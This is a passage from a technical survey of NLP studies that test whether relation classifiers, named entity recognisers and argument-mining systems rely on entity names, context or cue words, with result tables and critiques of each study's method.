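- The counterfactual test, contrastive masking, is the only one meant to change the correct label to another one.

The table has the F1 scores for all but the last.

| Input | Wiki80 | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 67.5 |
| Other names of the same type | 78.4 | 57.8 |
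| Similar words between the names | 81.6 | 60.4 |
| PWWS | 52.9 | 37.7 |
| HotFlip | 56.3 | 49.2 |
| Rarer words | 80.2 | 64.7 |
| Names only | 66.5 | 42.9 |
| Names hidden | 52.4 | 36.6 |

Li and colleagues checked 200 of the randomised sentences by hand and found only two with a wrong label, so most of the drop in scores on those tests comes from real classifier errors. But replacing context words with similar ones tests whether a classifier's predictions are stable, not whether it uses the context, because a classifier that ignored the context entirely would show no drop.

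They concluded from the last two rows that names contribute more than context. That comparison is biased against the context, because BERT had apparently not been trained with hidden names. When Li and colleagues hid half of the names during training, the score with hidden names rose to 55.8 on TACRED and 73.5 on Wiki80, while the same models scored 42.9 and 65.3 with only the names. With this training, the context contributed more than the names on both datasets, which agrees with the results Peng and colleagues got by training a separate model for each kind of input.

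### Masking the words that influenced the model

For contrastive masking, Li and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to BERT's prediction. They replaced the one or two words that contributed most with a meaningless token and set the correct label to "no relation". In their example, Hanks "lived in" New York City, and the edit masks both quoted words. Because the new label is always "no relation", they included that label when calculating F1. BERT's F1 was 87.7 on the original test set, 32.6 with one word masked and 45.1 with two.

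Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuned models cannot reason counterfactually. The evidence is weak, mainly because the new labels may be wrong. The masked words are the ones that influenced BERT, and a person might not need them to identify the relation. If BERT had relied on a comma, masking it would leave the relation clearly stated, and BERT would be right to keep its answer. Even masking the right word may leave enough evidence, since "in New York City" still suggests a residence without "lived". The higher score with two words masked fits this explanation, because the second mask removes more of the evidence.

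The size of the masked set is also puzzling. It has 15,509 examples, exactly as many as TACRED's test set, in which almost four out of five examples have no relation even before masking. If Li and colleagues masked every test example once, a BERT that ignored the masks would have scored somewhere near 79. Its actual score of 32.6 would mean that it started predicting relations in thousands of sentences where it had previously found none. That would be a reaction to strange input and little evidence about the use of context. Li and colleagues may instead have built the set mostly from sentences that state a relation, but they don't describe doing so.

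After further training on masked copies of the training sentences, BERT scored 89.0 with one word masked and 95.0 with two. It may have learned to notice missing evidence, or just to predict "no relation" whenever it saw the meaningless token, because every training sentence that contained the token had that label.

### Marking the evidence by hand

The correct label is more certain if people decide which words to mask. Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023), in *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, had annotators mark the words that justify each relation in 699 documents from DocRED. The dataset already listed the supporting sentences, but whole sentences are too coarse to compare with the words a model uses. In a passage about Czech gymnasts, a model and the annotators used the same sentence to determine Věra Čáslavská's citizenship. The annotators relied on the words "their nation", while the words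 that most influenced the model included her name, a year and a comma.

A document can support the same relation in several places, so editing one of them doesn't change the correct label. To find all the evidence, Chen and colleagues passed each document from one annotator to the next, hiding the words already marked as evidence. Annotators who could still infer the relation marked more words, and this continued until nobody had any to add. The annotations cover 7,342 relations and 27,732 evidence words, just under four per relation. At least 45.1% of the relations require reading more than one sentence. The annotators also found 44 relations in the original data that the documents don't support.

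### Masking and altering the evidence

Chen and colleagues then masked all of the evidence, replaced one word of it with an antonym, or replaced one word with a synonym. For forms of "be", they added "not" instead of using an antonym. They replaced words only where a single line of evidence supports the relation, which gave 2,002 antonym cases and 5,321 synonym cases.

The table shows the percentage of each model's original relation predictions that stayed the same after each edit. Ideally this would be 0% for masking and antonyms and 100% for synonyms. The F1 scores are for unedited documents. All the models except the first use RoBERTa, and the KD model had extra training on automatically labelled text.

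| Model | F1 | Evidence masked | Antonym | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 61.1 | 79.4 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 63.2 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| DocuNet | 63.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 | 97.2 |
| SSAN | 62.1 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 98.3 |
| EIDER | 64.3 | 85.4 | 92.8 | 97.9 |
| KD | 67.1 | 88.7 | 95.5 | 98.7 |

The masking failure is the more convincing of the two. Annotators had already failed to infer these relations from the masked text, yet every model kept at least 79% of its predictions. KD, which has the best F1, kept the largest share.

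The antonym result is harder to interpret because the procedure replaces the first evidence word that has an antonym, which isn't necessarily the word that states the relation. In one example, "ending at" replaced "starting at", and a model still gave 1 September 1939 as the start date of World War II, which is clearly wrong. But if "younger brother" becomes "older brother", the two people are still siblings and a model should keep its answer. Chen and colleagues assume that the edit always changes the label, and they don't report having people read the edited documents.

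Comparing antonyms with synonyms partly avoids this problem. A model that ignored meaning should change its predictions about equally often after either edit. SSAN kept 98.3% of its predictions after a synonym and 91.2% after an antonym, a difference of 7 points. The other models' differences are between 3 and 6 points. So the models seem to respond to the meaning of the evidence, though very little. The comparison is rough because the two edits cover different sets of relations.

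Names probably account for many of the unchanged predictions. Given only the two names, a model reached an F1 of 53, about 85% of its normal score. When Chen and colleagues masked all the names in a document, the six models scored between 6 and 35. When they replaced the names with ones that never occur in the training data, the models scored between 6 and 8. The drop with new names is far bigger than the one Meng and colleagues found on Re-DocRED with random replacements of exactly the same type. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their new names matched the old ones in type, so the scores may have dropped partly because the text no longer made sense.

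The models could have kept their predictions because they never use the evidence or because familiar names alone are enough for the prediction. Editing the evidence in documents with unfamiliar but plausible names would distinguish these two explanations. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues combined the two edits.

### Comparing a model's evidence with a person's

Chen and colleagues also measured directly whether the models rely on the words that the annotators marked. They scored each word with integrated gradients, a method that Li and colleagues had used in a modified form. It starts from a blank input $x'$ and moves in small steps to the real input $x$:

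$$g_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's score for the predicted relation and $x_i$ is one component of the vectors that represent the words. A word gets a high score if the prediction responds strongly as the word's vector grows from zero to its full value. Chen and colleagues often found entity names and full stops among the five highest-scoring words for each prediction.

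They summarised the match with the annotators as mean average precision (MAP), which is common in research on recommender systems. For one relation and its $K$ highest-scoring words, the average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + \dots + p_K r_K}{K}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the annotators marked the $i$-th word and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the share of marked words among the top $i$. MAP is the mean of this value over all relations. Suppose the evidence for Ed's date of birth is "was born" and a model's top four words are "Ed", "born", a comma and "was". The marked words rank second and fourth, and $p_i$ is 1/2 at both ranks, so the result is $(1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 0.25$.

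Chen and colleagues found that MAP was below 10% for all five models they could measure, and they conclude that the models fail to understand documents as people do. But the formula makes low values unavoidable when $K$ is large. If the model in the example had ranked "was" and "born" first, it would still have scored only $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$. In general, a perfect ranking of $m$ evidence words scores $m/K$ when $K$ is larger than $m$. With an average of 3.8 evidence words, the maximum is about 7.6% at $K = 50$ and 3.8% at $K = 100$, which Chen and colleagues mention as usual choices. Only the low values at small $K$ indicate a real mismatch.

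The models with higher MAP also tended to change more of their predictions when the evidence was missing. BERT-based ATLOP ranked first on both measures, and KD was at or near the bottom on both. This suggests that MAP partly reflects whether models use the evidence, but five models are too few to establish it.

### Edits by hand and by rule

Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues created their edits automatically once they had chosen the words, but people can write more natural ones. In *CORE* (2022), which is unrelated to the CoRE method, editors received two sentences, the first of which made the second definitely true or false. They had to reverse this by changing the second sentence as little as possible, and got three other sentences as a source of useful words. An editor working on relation classification must also leave both names alone and make sure the new relation holds between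 those two entities. This takes time, so handwritten sets tend to be small, like the 600 premises that Srikanth and Rudinger edited across their two datasets.

Zhang, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Automatically Generating Counterfactuals for Relation Classification*, produce edits by rule. Their method, CoCo, borrows words from a training sentence with a different label. It turns "They drank wine produced by wineries" into a statement of origin with the help of "They bought the grapes from farms":

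1. It parses both sentences into graphs that connect grammatically related words.
2. It looks for two entities with similar positions in their graphs, as measured by how central they are. "Wine" scores 1.24 and "grapes" 1.17, which is close enough. "Farms", at 0.56, is too far off.
3. It replaces a word next to "wine" with a word of the same kind next to "grapes", so "bought" takes the place of "produced". The result is "They drank wine bought from wineries".
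4. It assigns the label of the second sentence and runs a trained classifier on the result. If the classifier's prediction has changed, CoCo keeps the edit.

A second version swaps the words on the shortest path between the two entities in a graph of the sentence's meaning.

Because of the last step, CoCo's output isn't a fair test of the classifier that did the checking. CoCo keeps only edits that the classifier responded to, so even a classifier that nearly always ignores the context would look perfectly sensitive to it. Zhang, Qian and Zhang avoid this problem by using the edits for training. The check also doesn't guarantee that the new label is right or that the sentence makes sense. One of their examples is "The sisters are teenage refugees from lived in a violent home", which CoCo labels with the relation of a member to a collection. In another, wounds "caused by" scourging become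 wounds "caused produced by" it. They nevertheless describe CoCo's sentences as human-like. The four competing methods they show do no better, and one of them just deletes "from" in the sentence about the sisters.

### Edits by a language model

A large language model can write many fluent edits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 a definition of the task, one worked example and instructions to find and replace the words that determine the relation. It produced 370 edits from 500 SemEval sentences, compared with 71 from CoCo, and 1,881 edits from 1,994 TACRED sentences, compared with 90 from CoCo.

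Many of these edits had the wrong label. Li, Xu and colleagues examined 100 of them by hand, and the unreasonable ones mostly had one of two faults. In some, GPT-3.5 reversed the direction of the relation. For example, it changed a flight that "departs from" an airport into one that "arrives at" it. The edit was good, but GPT-3.5 labelled the flight as the destination. In others, the new relation held between the wrong entities. One original sentence is about the woods that furnish the best charcoal for painters, with "charcoal" and "painters" as the relation's arguments. GPT-3.5 edited it to say that beech and vine "are the origin of" the charcoal, but labelled charcoal and painters as an entity and its origin, although charcoal doesn't come from painters. This is the same mistake as assigning Ed's date of birth to John, but here it would make the test's reference answer wrong.

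GPT-3.5 was also a poor relation classifier, with an F1 of 44 to 47 on SemEval and 19 to 24 on TACRED, so it isn't surprising that it often misjudged the relation in its own sentences. Small models trained on a few TACRED examples per relation did worse when Li, Xu and colleagues added GPT-3.5's edits to the training data, which is further evidence of bad labels. They also found that GPT-3.5 tended to change relations into broad ones such as origin, so a test set made this way would contain many examples of a few relations and hardly any of the others.

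The study suggests keeping only edits that a small trained model labels as expected, or having a language model check the order of the entities. The first remedy has the same drawback as CoCo's final step, because it removes the edits that such models get wrong. The study used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Even so, a test made of generated edits needs the same human check as one made of replaced names, because when the classifier disagrees with the expected label, the error could be the generator's.

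### New cues in the edited sentence

Even when every edit is labelled correctly, a classifier can match "founded" and "sued" to their labels without checking who sued whom, just as it can with "born" and "died". It can also use "not" as a cue if the word occurs only in the edited sentences. Chen and colleagues mixed negations with antonyms and gave no separate result for negations. None of these studies covers hypothetical statements such as "Ed planned to found Acme". There also appears to be no published test of the large language models of 2025 and 2026 on negated or hypothetical relation statements.

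One way to rule out new cues is to use the same words in both versions:

> Ed founded Acme and sued Globex.
>
> Ed sued Acme and founded Globex.

For Ed and Acme, the correct label is the founder relation in the first sentence and "no relation" in the second. A model that relies only on word counts, the names, their types or the event-plus-type heuristic must give the same answer to both. The edit also leaves no masks or broken grammar. To get both right, a classifier has to connect each verb with its object.

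## Tests in named entity recognition

Named entity recognition (NER), the step before relation classification, finds the names in a text and labels each with a type, such as person, location or organisation. A system can get the type from the name itself or from the context, which here means the rest of the sentence.

The type of some names depends on context. "Washington" is a person in "Washington said she was tired" and a location in "they live in Washington". But context doesn't always settle the type. "Washington said" with nothing after it could refer to a person or to the US government, and "Washington won" could be about a tennis player or a team. Hardly anyone would need context to label "Alice" as a person, so a system that labels familiar names from memory can be right most of the time.

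### Names from other countries

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced names in the test set of CoNLL-2003, a standard NER benchmark of Reuters news stories. In their main experiment, they changed only the names of people. They listed 20 typical names for each of the 15 most populous countries, then substituted one name at a time for every person's name in the test set, replacing full names with full names and surnames with surnames. The United States has two lists, one of common names such as John Smith and a "difficult" one of Native American names, African American names, and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

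The tests covered BERT and two older LSTM networks, one that works from whole words and one that also uses their letters. The table shows F1 for people's names, averaged over the 20 names on each list.

| Names | LSTM (words) | LSTM (words and letters) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| US, common | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopia | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 |
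| Nigeria | 94.1 | 96.8 | 93.8 |
| US, difficult | 90.2 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

The sentences are the same in every row, so the differences come from the names. Nearly all of BERT's loss was in recall. With Vietnamese names, its precision stayed at 98.0 but its recall fell from 98.1 to 84.2, so it rarely labeled other words as people but missed many of the names.

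A few names had especially low scores. The word-based LSTM scored 37.8 on "Trinity Washington" and 37.9 on the Vietnamese name "My On", which looks like two English words. Such outliers don't explain the low averages, since the other 19 Vietnamese names still average only about 87. BERT had added difficulty with names like "My On" because the researchers used a version that ignores capital letters, which they say did better overall.

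Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the names of people, locations and organisations all at once. To avoid implausible sentences, such as one about withdrawing money from the Mayo Clinic, they sorted organisations by hand into groups such as banks, newspapers and sports teams, and replaced each organisation with another from its group. The word-based LSTM's score fell from 91.2 to 80.7 with Indian names and 73.6 with Vietnamese names. BERT's score fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese names.

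The LSTM made some of its errors in sentences with obvious clues. It labelled Tien Phong a person in "the Italian newspaper Tien Phong" and Hyderabad a location in "Bottom team Hyderabad". The researchers infer from this that systems probably ignore the context and label mostly by the word. That goes further than the evidence, because a system can use the context and still fail on unfamiliar names, as in relation classification.

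### The word alone and the context alone

In a companion study, *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the same team measured the two sources separately. They used CoNLL, MUC-6 (an older news dataset) and a set of Wikipedia articles. For the Wikipedia test, the systems had trained on CoNLL. The simplest system is a lookup table that gives each word the label it had most often in training.

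| System (F1) | CoNLL | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, full sentence | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Word only, simple classifier | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Context only, LSTM | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, full sentence | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

On every dataset, the word alone gave higher scores than the context alone. The LSTM results are more reliable because the researchers trained a separate network for the context. For BERT, they hid the word only at test time, which makes its context-only score harder to interpret, as with CoRE's masks.

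Other details make the context look more useful than it is. Only one word is hidden from the systems at a time, so most of a long name stays visible, as in "Yangon (hidden) of Technology". CoNLL also has many sports results like "France 0 Italy 1", which contain 32% of the organisation names in its test set. A system can learn a shortcut from this context, that a word next to a score is a team.

### How well people do without the name

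Agarwal and colleagues tested how well people could infer a word's entity type from context alone. They hid words in CoNLL sentences and asked three people to choose the type of each, with "not a name" as one option. The sample had 20 words that the context-only LSTM had labelled correctly and 200 that it had got wrong. The majority answer was right for 17 of the 20 but for only 47 of the 200 (23.5%). The majority chose a wrong label for another 55.5% of the 200, and there was no majority for the remaining 21%. In one sentence, which called Alessandra Mussolini "the granddaughter of (hidden)'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", the hidden word was "Italy", but most of the three people thought it was part of a person's name.

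In about three quarters of the LSTM's context-only errors, people couldn't identify the type from the sentence either. We can't reasonably expect a model to recover the type from context in those cases, and it makes sense for it to give more weight to the name. The 47 words that people did get right are better evidence of a weakness in the LSTM.

People also labelled the same 200 words without any context and were right on 132 of them (66%). The researchers had picked these words from the failures of a context-only system, so this result doesn't mean that names are almost three times as informative as context in general.

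With the word hidden, BERT got 66% of the 47 words right and 49% of the 153 that people couldn't work out. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from similar sentences in the training data. If so, a model can beat people at this task by learning patterns specific to one newswire, which help little with other texts.

### Names that recur in the training data

In CoNLL, 64.6% of the words in the test set's names also occur in names in the training set, so a lookup table can reach an F1 of 67.7. On Wikipedia text, where the overlap is 41.6%, the same table's F1 drops to 39.8. An ordinary test score therefore combines the ability to recognise new names with the ability to remember old ones.

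Xia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition*, looked for this memory in six models trained on CoNLL. They paired people's names from the training set with names from Wikidata that were not in it, and put both into the same sentence. Depending on the model and the sentence, the model was more confident about the training name in 57% to 75% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference may not come from CoNLL, however, because people in 1990s news are probably more famous than a random sample from Wikidata, and their names could have appeared more often in the pre-training data.

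Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, removed the useful information from names and retrained a BERT model on the altered data. They used ACE2005, a dataset with seven entity types, in which 58.4% of the test mentions also occur in the training set. That figure probably overstates the overlap in names, because ACE2005 also marks pronouns and phrases like "the president" as mentions.

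Their experiments remove three things:

- **Name regularity**, the typical form of a name, such as a first name followed by a surname. Every mention of "Putin", in training and test data alike, might become "the united". The model can still memorise that "the united" is a person, but the words no longer look like a name.
- **Mention coverage**, the overlap between training and test data. Each occurrence gets its own random words, so one "Putin" becomes "the united" and the next "which girl". Only the context is left to learn from.
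- **Context diversity**, the variety of sentences. The researchers kept a fraction of the training sentences and copied them with different names filled in.

| Data (F1) | People | Organisations | Weapons | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 81.8 |
| No name regularity | 73.4 | 44.3 | 33.3 | 62.3 |
| No regularity or coverage | 61.8 | 39.4 | 9.4 | 51.6 |

With context alone, the model reached an F1 of 51.6, or 63% of the original score. Context helped far more with recognising people than weapons. The variety of contexts mattered least. For people, organisations and political places such as countries, the score hardly improved once the model had 30% of the training sentences, as long as it still saw all the names. More training data seems to help mainly by supplying more names.

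Lin, Lu and colleagues also conclude that high coverage harms a model's ability to learn from context. The model's recall on mentions it had not seen in training was 46.7 when other names recurred and 54.0 when none did. The conclusion is plausible, since a model that can memorise the answers gains less from learning anything else, but the comparison looks uneven. When no names recur, practically the whole test set is new, and the precision and recall reported for "new" mentions combine to 51.6, the F1 for the full test set. When names do recur, the new mentions are only the 42% or so that had no match in training, and these may occur in harder sentences. Scoring the same mentions in both conditions would settle whether coverage caused the difference in recall.

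### Sentences that contradict the name

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) point out in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* that replacing a name with random words can leave a sentence in which no reader could identify the expected entity type. In "James won the league", for example, the name is the only clue to its type. They instead collected natural sentences in which the context settles the type and the name suggests a different one, such as "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", where Obama is a Japanese city.

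The researchers collected these sentences from Wikipedia, keeping those where an existing NER system was confidently wrong about the name and a simple model that saw only the surrounding words was right. A person then checked the results and removed 1.3%, which left 5,275 sentences. The researchers also built a control set with the same names in their expected roles, such as "Obama" for the president.

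| Model trained on CoNLL (F1) | CoNLL test | Control set | Context contradicts name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (LSTM) | 93.0 | 99.6 | 27.6 |
| ELMo (LSTM) | 92.5 | 98.2 | 31.7 |
| LSTM with BERT's word vectors | 91.9 | 98.1 | 38.3 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 98.5 | 75.6 |

This is the clearest evidence of name bias among the NER tests. The control set rules out the change from news to Wikipedia as an explanation, and the models found the boundaries of the names more than 99% of the time. The system that picked the sentences wasn't among those tested, so none of the models had the disadvantage that SpanBERT had on CRE. The sentences are unusually hard, though, so BERT wouldn't mislabel a quarter of the names in ordinary text.

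Flair and BERT score almost the same on the CoNLL test but differ by 48 points on the contradictory sentences, so the benchmark score does not measure this difference. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute BERT's advantage to its pre-training, which trained it to predict hidden words from their surroundings. When they fine-tuned a BERT network in which all weights except the word vectors started out random, it did about as badly as the LSTMs.

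### Changing both the names and the context

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, attacked names and context separately and then together. Their test data came from OntoNotes, a larger dataset with 18 entity types. They replaced most names with others of the same narrow class in Wikidata, such as Beijing with Bari, another big city, and made up names for people by combining random first names and surnames. To change the context, they replaced up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs per sentence with words that were possible but not very likely according to BERT.

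| System (F1) | Original | New names | New context words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Lin, Gao and colleagues infer from the larger drop with new names that the systems memorise names instead of reasoning from context. But the two attacks differ in strength, since the first replaces every name completely and the second leaves most of the sentence alone. The researchers also kept only names that the tested systems got wrong when given the name alone, whereas they chose the context edits for their effect on the LSTM, the weakest system. RoBERTa's 63.4 is therefore a worst-case score, like LUKE's on EntRED.

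The small loss from new context words doesn't show whether the systems use the context, because edits that keep the correct label test only stability. The sentences about Obama, the Japanese city, are a better test of whether a system uses the context.

### Large language models on rare names

Large language models still had trouble with unfamiliar names in 2025, although the newest models tested had closed most of the gap. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real but rare names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for instance, resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into short texts. One text read "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", followed by a sentence about a culprit who had stayed there for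 a few days. The models had to list the personal information in each text.

| System (recall, %) | Common first names | Rare names | Rare names like minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 86 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 81 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 97.4 | 72 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 98.1 | 69 | 10 |
| Flair | 96.5 | 83 | 41 |

GPT-5 did worse than Flair, an LSTM system from 2019. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which the researchers added after the paper's acceptance, found 92% to 93% of the rare names.

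The gap between common and rare names shows that the name affects the answer, but not that the models neglected the context, because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose texts that would suit both a person and a non-human entity. In a survey, 204 people recognised as human names only 66% of a selection of rare names that models often missed, and 33% of those that resembled minerals. They also mistook 40% of the non-human names for names of people. Many readers would make the same mistake as a model that treats the surname Adomite as a mineral.

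Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, reach a more favourable conclusion about eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the best model scored 93.9 on CoNLL. To check whether the models had memorised which names go with which labels, the researchers replaced the labels "person", "location" and so on with the letters A to D, and F1 changed by less than 0.2 points on average. They conclude that the models don't rely on memorised pairs, but the test can't show this because the models learned the new letters during fine-tuning. A model that has memorised Albright as a person only has to learn that B means "person". To test for memorisation, the researchers would have had to replace the names.

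The error analysis by Zhan and colleagues suggests that prior knowledge had some influence on the labels. Wrong entity types made up 38% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, compared with 29% for an older BERT system. In "Permian cash prices", Llama labelled "Permian" a location, although CoNLL's rules put adjectives derived from names in the miscellaneous category. The researchers think the model relied on prior knowledge of the Permian region instead of the dataset's guidelines.

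None of these studies repeats the name swaps in CoNLL on a recent large language model. The nearest equivalent is a question-answering study, *MemoReason* (2026), which replaced the names in documents with fictitious ones and asked 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct fell from 58.3% to 54.5% correct, a small but statistically significant loss. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model, had no significant loss from new names, but lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed.

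## Tests in argument mining

Argument mining is the task of finding the claims in a text, the reasons given for them, and which statements support or attack which others. "Argument" here has its everyday sense of a reasoned case. The marked items are whole statements instead of names, and the context is the text around them. In "Therefore, people should not smoke", the statement is "people should not smoke" and the context is "Therefore".

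Opitz and Frank (2019), in *Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis*, found that their classifiers relied mostly on the context around the marked statements, especially on linking words such as "however", and made little use of the statements themselves. The usual failure in relation classification is the reverse, where a model relies on the arguments and neglects their context.

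One of their examples has two statements about legalising marijuana. The first is that legalisation can increase use by teenagers, and the second is that it lets the government set age restrictions on buyers. The second attacks the first, because age restrictions would make it harder for teenagers to buy the drug. A reader can work this out from the statements alone. But many writers would put "however" between them, and then a classifier can identify the attack from that word alone.

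### Statements alone and context alone

Opitz and Frank used 402 persuasive student essays, 322 for training and 80 for testing. The annotators had marked clauses rather than full sentences, so most linking words fall outside the statements. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that works from hand-designed features such as a statement's words, grammar and position in the paragraph. Opitz and Frank trained a content-only version on the statements without their surroundings, a context-only version on the surroundings without the statements, and a full-access version on both.

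| Task (macro F1) | Content only | Context only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this statement support or attack another? | 57.3 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Does the first of two linked statements support or attack the second? | 56.3 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Do two statements have a support relation, an attack relation or neither? | 43.4 | 59.3 | 56.1 |

Only 92 of the 1,113 linked test examples are attacks, so the use of macro F1 matters. Always answering "support" would give a macro F1 of 47.8 on the first two tasks. Nearly all of the difference between the versions comes from the attacks. On linked pairs, every version has an F1 above 92 for support, but the F1 for attack is 20.3 with content only and 41.7 with context only.

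The context-only version beat the content-only version on every task, and on two tasks it also beat the version with full access. Its lead on linked pairs may be an artefact of the scoring. Its F1 scores for the two labels average 68.9, not the reported 70.8, possibly because Opitz and Frank averaged precision and recall before combining them. With plain averages, the lead shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.5. On the third task, the lead grows with plain averages (58.1 against 50.7). Opitz and Frank suggest that the context-only version may have done better because its fewer features reduce overfitting.

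The classifier represents a statement mainly by which words and grammatical patterns occur in it, which is a poor basis for working out that age limits reduce teenage use. A stronger language model could probably get much more from the same statements, so the low content-only scores don't show that the statements contain little information.

### Misleading contexts

As with names-only models, scores for separately trained versions don't show what the full-access version uses. Opitz and Frank therefore also changed the test data. In one test, they randomly swapped the contexts between test examples, so that a statement introduced by "However" might now follow "Moreover". In another, they deleted the context. The statements and the expected labels stayed the same in both.

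The content-only version wasn't affected, since its input doesn't include the context. The other two had scored higher than it on the original essays but now scored lower on every label, in some cases by more than 50 points. The full-access version could still have used the statements, so it must have depended heavily on the context.

Opitz and Frank admit that random contexts are artificial. Some of the performance loss may also come from unfamiliar input, as with masked text, because the classifier was not trained on missing or mismatched contexts. But anyone who collects arguments from many sources can face the same problem. If one statement about marijuana comes from a newspaper and another from a web forum, any "however" before the second refers to something else on the forum.

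### Which part should settle the answer

Like a context edit in relation classification, the random-context test keeps the marked items and changes the context, but the desired result is the opposite. A classifier should change its answer about Ed and Acme when "founded" becomes "sued", but it should keep its answer about the two statements on marijuana when "However" becomes "Moreover", because what they claim hasn't changed. A classifier that always followed the context would therefore pass the relation classification test but fail the random-context test.

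The part of the input a model should rely on therefore depends on the task. A model should use the context to identify a relation between two people, since names don't reveal who employs whom. It may be right to use the name itself to identify a name's type, as with "Alice". For support and attack between statements from different documents, the model should rely on the statements.

The evidence a program should use depends on its purpose, even for a single essay. Suppose a student writes "Exercise improves sleep. However, it strengthens the heart." A program meant to recover the structure the student intended can reasonably use "However", because the student chose it to signal the relation. A program meant to check the student's reasoning should detect that the two statements don't conflict. Most writers use linking words correctly, so ordinary test essays rarely distinguish these two programs.

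### Choosing a warrant

In the argument "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella", the warrant (the assumption linking the reason to the claim) might be that getting wet is bad. If getting wet were good, the same reason would support leaving the umbrella at home. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues built a test from this idea in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Each example has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants. The correct warrant makes the reason support the claim, while the alternative warrant makes it support the opposite claim.

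The examples come from reader comments on *New York Times* debates. *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues, 2020) describes how annotators wrote the alternative warrant first and then changed as little of it as possible to produce the correct one. Adding or removing "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence's meaning, so the word often appears in only one of the two warrants.

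The dataset has 1,970 examples, 444 of them for testing. People without training in the task got 79.8% right, and trained people 90.9%. *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, the organisers' summary of a competition on the dataset, reports that the best of 21 systems reached 71.2% accuracy and the runner-up 60.6%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) then fine-tuned BERT 20 times with different random seeds. The best run reached 77% and the median was 71.2%, but five runs failed to learn the task. They doubted that BERT had the world knowledge for such a score, so they looked for cues in the wording.

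### Productivity and coverage of a cue

A cue word can help a model choose only if it occurs in one warrant and not in the other. Niven and Kao call such examples applicable and define two measures for a cue $k$:

$$\text{productivity } \pi_k = \frac{\text{applicable examples where the warrant with } k \text{ is correct}}{\text{applicable examples}}$$

$$\text{coverage } \xi_k = \frac{\text{applicable examples}}{\text{all examples}}$$

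Productivity measures how reliable the cue is, and 0.5 means it is useless. Coverage measures how often it is available. If a model picks the warrant that contains the cue whenever it can and otherwise guesses, its expected accuracy is $\xi_k \pi_k + (1 - \xi_k)/2$. The last column of the table applies this formula to "not", the strongest single-word cue that Niven and Kao found.

| Data | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy from "not" alone |
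|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Development | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

The word "not" alone can't explain a score of 77%, because it is a useful cue in the training data but nearly useless in the test data. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and word pairs such as "will not". They also report that BERT depended less on "not" than two simpler models, and that it had learned when to ignore the word.

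### What BERT could do with the warrants alone

To measure all the cues together, Niven and Kao trained BERT on partial inputs.

| Input | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| Everything | 77.0% | 71.2% |

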